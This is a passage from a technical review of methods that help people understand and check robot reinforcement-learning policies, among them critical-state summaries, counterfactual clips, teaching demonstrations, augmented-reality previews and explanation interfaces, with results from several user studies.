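$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)>t$$

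where $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the average Q-value of all the actions available in that state and *t* is a threshold. The program takes the Q-values and a collection of states, computes this difference for each state and outputs those above the threshold.

The formula looks almost the same as the one in HIGHLIGHTS, but the two can rank states differently. At the top of the stairs, the average Q-value is 0.4, so the gap between best and average is 3.8. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot. Stopping has a Q-value of 4.2 and each of the three other actions has −2. The gap between best and worst is 6.2, less than half the gap at the stairs, but the gap between best and average is 4.65, which is larger than at the stairs. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the worst possible mistake, however unlikely, while critical states are those where most actions are mistakes. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness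 in their measure, since a robot with many possible actions may have one so bad that no policy would ever take it.

Huang and colleagues also give a definition that does not require Q-values. If a policy assigns a probability to each action, a state is critical when the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below a threshold. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. If one action has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

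This works only if the policy acts randomly when the choice does not matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for randomness to the training reward. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator reduces every steering command above a limit to that limit, the policy can vary its commands above the limit without changing how the car moves.

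The viewer compares the policy's critical states with their own idea of where care is needed. The car might treat an empty pedestrian crossing as a place where it must stop, which is a false alarm. The summary might contain no clip of a person crossing the road where there are no markings. Or it might show the car driving through a red light. A viewer who finds any of these discrepancies can refuse to use the car. If they use it anyway, they should let it drive in situations they have seen it handle correctly and take over in dangerous situations missing from the summary.

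Huang and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They recruited 72 Mechanical Turk workers and used a policy for Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They made summaries of the policy by hand. One group saw a correct summary, four groups saw summaries with one error each, different for each group, and a sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. All the workers then decided whether they would take control in each of six situations. In two of these, the ball was about to reach the paddle.

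People whose summary showed a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct summary (p < 0.0001 for each). False alarms and omissions had no significant effect on these ratings. People whose summaries had these errors took control somewhat more often when the ball was close, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could detect only large effects. The pattern is still plausible, because viewers can see a wrong action on the screen but have to think of a situation they weren't shown to notice an omission.

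Almost half of the viewers who saw the correct summary also took control unnecessarily when the ball was close, although they had just watched the policy handle similar balls correctly. They tended to do so less often than people who knew only the 95% figure. Huang and colleagues conclude from this experiment, and a second one with trained policies, that seeing critical states helps people develop more appropriate trust than watching the policy act.

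### What a gap between Q-values cannot reveal

Both rules depend on the robot's own estimates, which are worst where the robot has learned least. Suppose the robot rarely came near the stairs during training, so its Q-value for driving forward is 4.5 instead of −10. Driving forward now appears to be the best action, and the gap between the best and worst actions shrinks from 14.2 to 0.9. The robot drives down the stairs in the simulation, but HIGHLIGHTS may well leave out that clip and show one of a narrow door instead. Amir and Amir note that poorly trained agents might not recognise the states that people consider important. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if at least one of them had learned about the stairs.

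The rules also miss anything the user forgot to include in the reward, which matters even more to someone revising a specification. If nobody included a penalty for driving through the bedroom while someone is asleep, the route through the bedroom and the route around it have almost the same Q-value. The rules then treat the state in which the robot chooses between them as unimportant, so the user never sees the clip that would have reminded them of the missing penalty. More accurate learning does not help, because the Q-values are already correct for the stated reward. A random clip could show the bedroom by chance.

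Policies that imitate human demonstrations often lack Q-values. The entropy rule may still work for them if they output probabilities, but low entropy then means only that the demonstrators acted consistently in that situation, perhaps from habit. It is a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be.

### Starting the policy where it would not normally go

Even perfect Q-values can't help select a state that never comes up in the simulation. A vacuum robot that always starts from its dock in the kitchen may take the same route every day. If its owner starts it in the bedroom instead, none of the recorded runs will resemble what it does there.

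Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, dealt with this by moving the robot before recording it. Their method needs the policy, a simulator and a second policy, the *explorer*, whose only job is to reach unfamiliar places:

1. Run the original policy and pause it at a random point.
2. Let the explorer take over for a fixed number of steps.
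3. Give control back to the original policy and record what it does from there.

The output is a set of clips that begin in unusual states. The explorer reaches these states through ordinary actions, so the robot could get into them too. If a program placed the robot at random positions instead, many of them might be impossible to reach, such as the inside of a wall.

Frost and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, with a simulated agent in a grid of four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its true behaviour from three videos. One false video showed an agent that always succeeded, and the other showed an agent that failed in a visibly different way. Each group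 had ten people, who each answered ten questions.

People who had seen counterfactual clips chose correctly 36% of the time, compared with 15% for critical states and 4% for random clips. The difference was significant, but random guessing would score 33%, so the counterfactual clips barely helped. The gap was large because the other clips misled people. Those clips showed only runs from the room where the agent had trained, and there it usually succeeded. Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which is presumably why viewers picked the video of the agent that always succeeded.

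In the second task, people predicted whether an agent would reach its goal from a given position. They were right 69% of the time with counterfactual clips, 64% with critical states and 63% with random clips, and the differences were not significant. Each of the two policies could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "it will fail" would have scored about 75%, higher than any of the groups.

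This was a favourable setting for the method, because the grid was simple enough for the researchers to program a perfect explorer by hand. A real household robot would have to learn to explore. Even with a perfect explorer, the method cannot show states that are unreachable in the simulator, such as a room behind a door that is always locked there. It also does not help when the real world responds differently everywhere, for example because the floor is more slippery than the simulated one. It may still help if only a few spots differ. A loose rug might push the robot off course, but it would then be in an unusual position on a normal floor, and a counterfactual clip may have shown what it does there.

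### Clips chosen for what the viewer will infer

None of these rules accounts for what the viewer already knows or will conclude. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) selected behaviours based on how the viewer reasons, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. They assumed that viewers try to infer the robot's goal and use it to predict what the robot will do next. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped, because a person infers the robot's reward function.

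The example is a self-driving car whose reward is a weighted sum of features such as efficiency and distance from other cars. The program receives the true weights, other weights that a viewer might consider possible, and a set of traffic situations. For each situation, it works out how the car would drive and how much seeing this would raise the viewer's belief in the true weights. It adds the clip that would raise this belief most to the summary, then repeats until no further clip would help or the summary has ten clips.

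Suppose the viewer thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious, moderate or pushy, and it is moderate. On an empty road, all three would drive the same way, so a clip of the car there leaves the probability of "moderate" at one third. Only a pushy car would merge into a small gap in front of another vehicle, so a clip of the car waiting and merging behind rules out "pushy" and raises the probability to one half. Only a cautious car would wait when the gap is large, so a clip of the car merging in front rules out "cautious" as well. The program shows these two clips and stops.

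Real viewers are less exact and may misjudge distances or fail to notice that a pushy car would have driven differently. If each contradicting clip only reduces a wrong candidate's weight to a fifth of its previous value, the probability of "moderate" after the same two clips is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 71%. Two more such clips raise it to 93%. Ordinary viewers therefore need extra clips that would be redundant for a perfect reasoner.

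Huang and colleagues compared several models of such inexact viewers with the exact model by testing how well people could anticipate the simulated car in new situations. One inexact model led to significantly better predictions than the exact model, and the others did about as well as the exact model. As with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, variety also helped, and people predicted better when the clips covered the full range of the car's strategies, including both merging in front and merging behind. The best results came from using the successful inexact model and also requiring the clips to cover every strategy.

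### People do not always look for a goal

The approach fails if viewers do not reason about rewards. They might instead remember what the robot did in a similar situation and expect it to do the same again. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues compared the two possibilities in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). For a viewer who infers rewards, their program chose demonstrations that narrow down the reward function as much as possible. For a viewer who predicts from similar examples, the program added one example at a time, each time choosing the one that would most improve those predictions.

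The researchers first tested the summaries on simulated viewers in a gridworld, a small Pac-Man maze and a simulator of HIV treatment. With few exceptions, a simulated viewer reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for its own way of reasoning. On the gridworld questions that the researchers later gave to people, simulated viewers scored between 78% and 100% with a matching summary and between 11% and 22% with the other summary.

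Lage and colleagues recruited 147 Mechanical Turk workers for the experiment with people. Each worker saw one summary of either the gridworld policy or the HIV treatment policy and predicted the policy's action in nine new states. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs and showed each patient's condition as a bar chart.

| Task | Summary for imitation | Summary for reward inference | Random guessing |
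|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the most similar chart, and only one described reasoning about what the treatment was meant to achieve. The summary made for imitation was significantly better in this task. In the gridworld, the type of summary made no difference. There, 27% of participants described looking for a goal, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify.

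Gridworld participants who said they looked for a goal got 66% of the answers right, compared with 27% for those who said they used imitation. This suggests that a single summary will not suit everyone, even within one task. It does not prove that looking for a goal is the better method, because people who happened to work out the policy would naturally describe it in terms of its goal.

A model of the viewer can also be wrong in its details. Some participants thought the gridworld agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that only the colour of the tiles mattered. A program that chooses examples to show which colours the agent prefers cannot account for this belief. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation in unfamiliar domains. If so, the owner of a household robot might predict its behaviour by looking for a goal when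 it fetches a toy, but by imitation when they do not understand the purpose of what it is doing.

### Demonstrations that contradict what the viewer expects

The most informative demonstration for a perfect reasoner may be a poor one for a beginner. Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested this in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simulated delivery robot in a gridworld with patches of mud. Each demonstration limits the reward functions that the robot could have. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for entering mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. An existing algorithm by Brown and Niekum converts all possible demonstrations into inequalities like this, removes the redundant ones and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. This produces a very short list of demonstrations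 containing everything a perfect reasoner needs.

Showing people the most informative demonstrations did not work especially well. Lee and colleagues recruited 162 participants through Prolific for two studies, in which people watched demonstrations in three gridworld tasks and then had to find the best route in new grids. In the first study, participants found the best route 61% of the time after seeing the two or three most informative demonstrations, 65% after moderately informative ones, and 67% after the least informative ones. These differences were not significant, but participants rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

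The second study showed five demonstrations per task. Working up from easy ones to harder ones made no difference overall, but on the most difficult tests people did better if they had seen only highly informative demonstrations (46% against 34%). Simplifying the pictures helped more. Leaving out mud that did not affect the route, and changing as little as possible from one demonstration to the next, raised scores on the difficult tests from 31% to 45%.

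The following year, the same team made the choice depend on what the viewer had already seen. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that loses one point for each step and three for entering mud. Someone who has seen it take two extra steps to avoid mud knows that mud is bad, but not how bad, and might well expect it to take four extra steps too. A good second demonstration therefore shows the robot driving straight through a single patch of mud when the detour would take four extra steps. The viewer now knows that the penalty for entering mud is between two and four times the penalty for a step.

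To find such demonstrations, the program keeps a model of the rewards that the viewer still considers possible. It samples rewards from this model and, for each one, works out which route a viewer who believed in it would expect on each available grid. It then compares these routes with the robot's actual route and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most rewards. It updates the model and repeats the process until no demonstration would rule out any more.

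Lee and colleagues tested this on 216 Prolific users with three gridworld tasks. A comparison group saw demonstrations chosen by the team's earlier method, which considers only routes that differ from the robot's by one action. People who saw the new demonstrations did worse on easy tests (83% correct against 90%) and better on hard tests (44% against 37%), with no significant difference overall. They also reported more mental effort.

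The averages don't separate out the half of each group that saw demonstrations introducing the reward's features gradually, for example mud first and battery charging later.

| Choice of demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on viewer's beliefs | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Based on viewer's beliefs | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
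| Earlier method | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Earlier method | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |

Only the group that met all the features at once did worse on easy tests. The group that met them gradually did as well as any other on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones, though the differences between the four groups on hard tests may be due to chance. These results fit the researchers' explanation that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected, and suggest that the loss on easy tests is avoidable. However, the gradual group reported the most mental effort.

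The model of the viewer was good at predicting which tests people would get wrong. Lee and colleagues rated a test as hard if few of the rewards that the viewer still considered possible would lead to the correct route. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and their confidence fell as the difficulty rose. An interface could use this rating to warn users when they have probably misjudged what the robot will do.

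Showing people clips that contradict their expectations is a promising way to help them revise a policy. The user of the coffee robot believed that a high-priority goal always takes precedence. A program that modelled this belief would show the robot leaving the coffee on the kitchen counter, because the user would have predicted something else. However, participants in the studies described here could not change the policy they were watching, so there is no evidence yet that such clips lead to better revisions.

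The methods of Huang, Held and colleagues and of Lee's team also have a limitation in principle, because they assume that the robot acts perfectly for some reward function and that the viewer knows which features matter. A half-trained policy breaks the first assumption. If the robot drives through mud because it has never learned about mud, a viewer who trusts the demonstration will conclude that the penalty for mud is low. They may then increase the penalty when the robot needs more training instead.

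A program that chooses all its demonstrations in advance cannot detect when a viewer has misunderstood one. *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes a system that tests viewers between demonstrations. It keeps many guesses about what the viewer believes and adjusts the weight of each after every demonstration and answer. If the viewer gets a question wrong, the system explains the mistake, shows a simpler demonstration of the same point and asks further questions until the viewer gets one right. In a user study then under review, this reduced *regret*, the amount by which people's answers fell short of the best possible reward, by 41% compared with a baseline. Participants found the system more usable in one of the two tasks. The lesson and its questions take time, and viewers may need another lesson after each revision because the robot's policy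 may have changed.

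## Showing the policy in simulation, in augmented reality and on the real robot

Where a program shows a policy can affect which faults the user sees. Most of the clips in the studies so far were animations on a computer screen. A headset can instead draw a virtual robot over the user's own table, or the real robot can carry out the policy while the user watches.

### What a simulator leaves out

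A program can show a policy on a screen by repeatedly giving it a simulated state, applying the action it outputs, computing the next state and drawing the result. The animation can start from any state and be repeated exactly, and a simulated crash does no damage. Animations also take less time than physical runs. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (2024), Qian and Unhelkar let people request examples of a robot's behaviour either as animations or on the physical robot. For people who used both, the averages work out to about six seconds per animation and 48 seconds per physical run.

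The robot in that study sorts blocks from six places on a table into two bins. It takes tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones. The gripper and each of the six places can hold one of the four types of block or nothing, which makes 5⁷ = 78,125 states. The researchers computed the policy by value iteration, so it should be optimal in every state.

The real robot never receives the state, however. It has two depth cameras, and a vision program turns their images into an estimate of what is in each place. If *o* is what the robot senses and *f* is the vision program, the robot's action is

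$$a=\pi\bigl(f(o)\bigr)$$

If the simulator feeds the true state to π and leaves out *f*, a policy that works in simulation can still fail on the real robot. For example, the sorting robot assumes that each place holds at most one object. If someone leaves a small green block in front of a tall red one, the vision program might report only the small block. The robot would then pick up a tall green block from another place instead of the tall red one. The simulator cannot produce this mistake because it has no state with two blocks in one place. A user who saw it on the real robot might conclude that the robot prefers green blocks and raise the reward for red ones, which would not fix the mistake.

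People are also hard to simulate. A simulated person who wanders at random does not step aside for the robot or reach for the same cup as the robot.

With enough recorded video of a robot, engineers can replace a hand-built simulator with a trained video model, which predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's action. To preview a policy, a program gives the policy the current image, passes the action it chooses to the video model, gives the predicted image back to the policy, and repeats this until the task ends. The preview looks like a film of the user's own kitchen, including the clutter. Because the policy acts on images, as it does on the real robot, the preview can also reveal some perception errors.

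But errors in the predictions accumulate. If each predicted second has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 30-second preview has only about a 55% chance of being right throughout. A wrong preview may look as realistic as a right one, so a video of a gripper lifting a toy can persuade viewers even if the real toy would slip. A useful test with non-experts would therefore have to include previews that show the robot succeeding at tasks it fails in reality, and count how many of them viewers believe.

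### A movement drawn over the real table

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to the user's view of the real world, usually through a headset or a tablet. To preview a robot arm's movement, a program computes the positions the real arm will pass through and draws a virtual arm in each one. The display doesn't need a model of the table or the objects on it, because the user can see the real ones.

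In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) measured how well a mixed-reality headset helps people judge a robot arm's movement. They asked 32 novices whether each of 14 arm movements would hit any of the blocks on a table. The researchers had arranged the blocks so that it was hard to see them all from one side. Every participant judged the movements in three ways. With the headset, they saw the planned movement as a series of virtual arms over the real table. On a monitor, they saw the same virtual arms in a point cloud from a depth camera, and could change the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. In the third condition, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit something.

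A viewer who predicts a collision every time will catch every collision, so the researchers also calculated a measure that corrects for this:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of colliding movements that the viewer labels as colliding, *F* is the share of safe movements that the viewer labels as colliding, and *z* converts each share to a score on the standard normal distribution. A viewer who always gives the same answer scores 0. A viewer who labels 84% of the colliding movements and 16% of the safe ones as colliding scores about 2.

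| Display | Correct answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 |
| Real arm with a stop button | 60% | 0.82 |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, and it cut the average time per decision by 7.4 seconds, or 62%, compared with the monitor. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the real arm.

People did worst with the real robot, where they had to decide while it was moving and couldn't see where it would go next. They also did these trials first and saw the same 14 movements in every condition, so practice may explain part of the gap. The comparison between the headset and the monitor is more reliable because the researchers alternated which came first. But the monitor showed the blocks as a cloud of points, while people with the headset saw the blocks themselves, so a better scan might have narrowed the difference.

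The advantage may also depend on the task. *A 3D Mixed Reality Interface for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes a test in which 16 people controlled robots through a headset and ten others used RViz, a viewer popular with robot programmers. The headset seemed better for complex tasks with several robots, but it was neither better nor worse with one robot on a single floor. Many headset users had trouble dragging virtual objects because the headset lost track of their hands, while some RViz users struggled to find a good viewpoint.

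The movements in Rosen and colleagues' study came from a motion planner, so each had one path to show. A preview of a learned policy shows the user what the robot will do when the table is arranged as it is now, but little about what the robot would do if the toy were on the porch.

### Looking for errors before the robot moves

Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*, used augmented reality to check behaviour that people had taught a robot. They wanted to know what it could add to conventional simulators such as RViz. Their tool plays a virtual simulation within the real surroundings and describes the current action, which could help a viewer notice, for instance, that the robot is reaching for the red cube during a step labelled as picking up the blue one. They built three designs with different combinations of interface and display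 technology, and tested with 18 participants how well these helped people detect errors. One advantage they name is more realistic feedback without having to model the whole environment. This makes a preview easier to prepare, but does not necessarily help people find more errors.

For *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a later thesis that Diehl supervised, Gad (2024) prepared ten previews of a virtual arm moving two cubes. Three were correct. The other seven showed failures such as dropping a cube too early, not closing the gripper or taking the cubes in the wrong order. Users identified 97% of the failures, and being able to replay the robot's actions helped them.

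This figure is less impressive than it looks. If users only had to say whether something had gone wrong, a person who reported a failure every time would have scored 100%. The false alarms in the three correct previews matter just as much, and *d′* would account for them. Gad's robot also followed a written plan, and most of the faults were obvious. It would be harder to spot the fault in a learned policy that puts its gripper in almost the right place.

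Gad's previews were also limited because a virtual gripper cannot move a real cube. The real cubes stayed where they were while coloured slabs marked where they would have ended up. In *Train your robot in AR*, participants taught a holographic robot simple tasks with holographic kitchen items. The robot can handle these items, but a program must again simulate the physics, with all the errors of an on-screen simulation.

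### Correcting a skill where it appears

A user who spots an error over the real table may want to fix it there. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *ARC-LfD* (2021), built a system for doing this with skills learned from demonstration. The user guides the robot's arm through the task by hand, eight times in the paper's examples. The system then works as follows:

1. Align the recordings in time and divide them into *keyframes*, which are groups of similar arm positions, such as those just above a bowl.
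2. Fit a probability distribution to the positions in each keyframe.
3. Draw one position from each distribution and show it in the headset as a virtual gripper. The colours run from green to grey to indicate the order, and a gripper that breaks a constraint turns bright red.
4. When the user adds or changes a constraint, draw new positions, discard those that break it, fit the distributions again and update the display.

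The robot performs the skill by moving through positions sampled from the final distributions, and a motion planner computes the path between them.

The user can set three types of constraint. A height limit appears as a horizontal plane, and a limit on the gripper's rotation appears as a cone and a fan. To keep the gripper above a target, such as a real bowl, the user places a virtual cylinder over it, adjusts the cylinder's radius and chooses the keyframes to which the constraint applies. Such a constraint is a much more local revision than a new reward, because the user decides which part of the movement it covers.

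Luebbers and colleagues tried the system on three tasks. The robot placed a rectangular object in a tight-fitting crate that was sometimes horizontal and sometimes vertical, carried an object across a table after the researchers put a stack of foam in the way, and poured the contents of a cup into a bowl in two places. In each task, changing a constraint was enough to adapt the skill, without new demonstrations. Viewing the skill, changing it and approving the result took two minutes on average. But the user was a member of the research team, so the trials do not show whether a non-expert would choose the right constraint. In an earlier paper, *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, the group planned to compare the headset with a flat screen and with no display, but *ARC-LfD* does not include that comparison.

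Constraints can only select from behaviour that the demonstrations cover. Suppose the gripper's height in a keyframe is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A minimum height of 25 cm would discard 84% of the positions, which still leaves plenty. A minimum of 40 cm would leave only about three in 100,000, so the user would be better off giving new demonstrations. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that the crate and pouring tasks worked only because the original demonstrations were varied enough.

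The preview also shows only the gripper at a series of points, not the rest of the robot or the path between the points. The robot's forearm could therefore hit the foam even if every virtual gripper is safely above it.

A headset can show things that nobody could see by watching the robot. *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that learned to open bottles from 20 recordings of people's hands. It could not open medicine bottles with a safety lock, because the lid must be pushed down while it is twisted, and a push looks the same to a camera as no push. The headset displayed the sequence of actions the robot had learned, its progress through them and readings such as the force it was applying. The user could see that there was no push and add one. Users can edit the policy this way only because it is a readable graph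 of actions.

### Teaching and testing with a virtual arm

*Rampa* (Dogangun, Bahar and colleagues, 2024) also uses a headset for giving the demonstrations. The user pinches two fingers and draws a path in the air, and a virtual copy of an industrial arm follows it. The user can rewind a wrong path and redraw part of it. The system can then train a model on several saved paths. The model is a probability distribution over whole paths, so the user can place a virtual cube in the room and have the model generate a path through it that is similar to the saved ones. The virtual arm performs this path before the user sends it to the real arm.

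The researchers tested the system on ten people with no experience of robotics or augmented reality and ten with experience of robotics. Each participant gave demonstrations with *Rampa* and by moving the real arm by hand. They had to take a ball through a basketball hoop, use a hanging chain to lift an object, and avoid obstacles of different sizes. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Task | Novices, headset | Novices, by hand | Experienced, headset | Experienced, by hand |
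|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 7.5 | 33.3 | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Chain and hook | 19.2 | 92.1 | 17.7 | 69.5 |
| Three obstacle paths | 40.9 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 63.4 |

With the headset, novices were about as fast as experienced users, but when moving the arm by hand they were clearly slower in the first two tasks. Participants rated *Rampa*'s usability at 82.75 out of 100, compared with 62.38 for moving the arm by hand, and 19 of the 20 considered *Rampa* safer. The times for the hoop and chain tasks exclude failed attempts. In the chain task, novices averaged 1.4 attempts with the headset and 1.2 by hand, too small a difference to cancel the time they saved.

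These results concern teaching, and provide little evidence about whether people can judge what the robot has learned. The obstacle task comes closest to testing this. After participants had trained a model, the researchers put down an object of a new size, and participants placed a marker above it to generate a path. The researchers scored this path by comparing it with one from another model, which they had trained on the demonstrations with the objects' heights as an additional input. The average error was similar for both ways of teaching. But the researchers did not test whether participants would have noticed a path that hit the object.

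*Rampa* also measures how far a preview can be from reality. The user aligns the virtual arm with the real one by placing a headset controller on a holder at the robot's base. Over ten trials, the real arm ended up an average of 2 cm from its target, so if a virtual gripper passes 1 cm from a cup, the real one may knock it over. The system warns of collisions with fixed objects that it has scanned, but it cannot predict how a chain will swing when the arm pulls it. Mistakes in the preview can cause damage if the user trusts it and sends the movement to the robot.

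### When the display shows too much

Chandan, Albertson and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Visualization Policies of Augmented Reality for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people work better when a headset doesn't show a robot's path, position, forces and constraints all at once. They built VARIL, a program that learns when to show each graphic. To train it, one of the researchers watched a simulated warehouse and switched graphics on and off according to what seemed useful. The program recorded the situation and the researcher's choices every four seconds, and learned from 6,000 such examples to make similar choices.

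The 25 participants used a web browser instead of a headset. Each controlled a virtual worker who unloaded boxes from 12 robots, and tried three displays. One always showed each robot's position and planned path, one showed paths with a map and arrows to robots out of view, and the third was VARIL. Teams finished significantly faster with VARIL than with either of the other displays. Participants also found VARIL less distracting and said it made the robots easier to keep track of, but they did not find the task significantly less mentally demanding.

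These participants were trying to get a job done with robots that worked properly. Someone looking for faults might instead want to see the path that an expert would hide as routine. For inspection, it is probably better to start with few graphics and let the user switch on the rest.

### Running the policy on the robot

On the physical robot, nothing has to be modelled, because the viewer sees the real sensors, motors and objects, including any differences from the simulator that nobody had thought of. However, each run takes time and wears out parts, somebody has to put the objects back afterwards, and a mistake can break something or hurt someone. The viewer cannot rewind a run or repeat it exactly. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a robot drops a cup in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 60% chance that it will not drop one in ten runs.

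Qian and Unhelkar combined animations with runs on the real robot. Their motivating example is a nurse who needs to know when to rely on a robot assistant, but they tested the system on the block-sorting task with 24 people at Rice University. A program chose some examples to help people work out the robot's priorities, and followed each with a quiz. Users could also set up their own situations. One group could watch only animations, while the other could also ask for examples on the real robot and put anything on the table. One person used a shoe, and another tried a green packet of chewing gum and green markers to see whether the robot would mistake them for green blocks.

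Everyone then answered 15 questions about ordinary situations, using the animated robot, and 15 about unexpected situations, using the real one. The unexpected situations included several objects in one place, unfamiliar objects and a change in the room's lighting.

| Training | Ordinary situations | Unexpected situations | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animations only | 97% | 75% | 3.4 minutes |
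| Animations and real robot | 100% | 81% | 13.5 minutes |

Animations were enough for ordinary situations. In unexpected ones, the groups differed by less than one question out of 15, which was not significant (p = 0.20). Even if this difference was not due to chance, it might be explained by time, since the group with the real robot spent about four times as long learning. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people who learned without the real robot guessed, often correctly, that it would ignore objects it did not know.

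Participants nevertheless rated the physical robot's importance for learning at 6.2 out of 7, and none wanted to train with only one version of the robot. One wrote that the virtual robot was more satisfying because it was faster, but said this impression might be wrong because the real robot failed in ways the virtual one did not. Participants in an earlier six-person trial said that animations gave them a quick overall understanding, while the real robot helped them check the simulation and test the sensors.

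The experiment probably understates the value of physical runs. The researchers tried to make the robot behave the same way in both versions, so people had little chance to discover errors in the simulated physics. A stronger test would have included a gripper that slipped only in reality.

At the speeds in this study, a user could watch about 100 animations or 12 physical runs in ten minutes. It makes sense to use animations to show the robot's ordinary priorities and to save physical runs for situations that the simulator cannot represent, such as two blocks in one place, though the user still has to think of those situations.

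## Letting viewers ask questions and read explanations

A clip of the robot picking up a toy in the kitchen doesn't show what it would do if it were already holding something. More clips could answer such questions one at a time. Several research groups have instead built systems that let people ask about a policy or read a description of it. One sentence can describe what the robot does in thousands of states, but it can also be false, and someone who reads it without watching the robot may never notice.

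### From a log to a sentence

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), Hayes and Shah described an early system that lets people ask when a robot takes a certain action, what it does in a certain situation, and why it did not do something else. The system needs a log of each state and the action the robot took, which it records after engineers mark the parts of the control code worth recording. It also needs a list of yes-or-no conditions, each with a phrase attached, such as "I am in the kitchen".

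Suppose the toy-fetching robot has three conditions: it is in the kitchen, it sees the toy, and its gripper is empty. A user asks, "When do you pick up the toy?" The program then works as follows:

1. Find every logged state in which the robot picked up the toy.
2. Write each one in terms of the conditions. Here there are two combinations, "in the kitchen, toy in view, gripper empty" and "not in the kitchen, toy in view, gripper empty".
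3. Look for the shortest expression that covers these combinations and excludes those in which the robot did something else. The two differ only in the room, so the program drops the room.
4. Put the remaining phrases into a template: "I pick up the toy when I see the toy and my gripper is empty."

For a "why not" question, the program compares the current state with similar states in which the robot takes the other action.

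The program derives the sentence logically from the log, so it cannot simply invent a habit. The sentence can still mislead if the vocabulary is too coarse. If the robot picks up only upright toys but the vocabulary has no condition for "upright", the program cannot distinguish standing toys from fallen ones, and any sentence it produces will be wrong about one of them. The sentence can also mislead if the log covers too few situations. If every logged case of "not in the kitchen" was in the bedroom, a sentence using that condition still covers the porch, where the robot has never tried the task.

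Length is another problem. Ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and a policy with many exceptions may need a very long sentence.

### Why, why not and when

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues try to keep the answers to viewers' questions short. Their interface, PolicyExplainer, draws each answer as a coloured line through the features that matter. It bases the answers on a decision tree that it trains to copy the policy. Each branch of the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, gives an action.

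The program answers "Why this action?" by following the tree from the top to the leaf for the current state and listing the conditions it passes. For "Why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the policy would choose the alternative, then shows the conditions for both. For "When do you take this action?", it collects all leaves with that action and shows the three that cover the most states. Showing only three keeps the answer readable, but selecting them by number of states rather than danger could easily leave out a rare case in which the robot drives towards the stairs.

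In their block-stacking example, Mishra and colleagues describe StackBot, a simulated robot that carries two boxes to a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. It has room for both but only ever carries one at a time. They imagine a user who sees it pass a box without picking it up and asks why not. The user learns that the robot picks up a box when it is carrying nothing, and the answer to a "when" question confirms that this holds everywhere. Someone who only watched would need several runs to rule out other explanations, such as a preference for one of the boxes.

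But the user has learned only when the robot does this, not why. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for picking up a box, 350 for delivering it and 500 for finishing. With these rewards, a robot already standing on the second box should normally pick it up to save another trip. Mishra and colleagues say that they trained the robot to be cautious, and its Q-value for picking up the second box is slightly lower than for moving on. The user can't tell from either fact whether the caution is part of the reward or a result of poor learning. A user who wants the robot to carry both boxes together therefore wouldn't know whether to change the reward or train the robot for longer.

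The answers also describe the tree, which is only a copy of the policy. A common measure of how well a copy π̂ matches the original π is its *fidelity*, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(s)=\hat{\pi}(s)\bigr]$$

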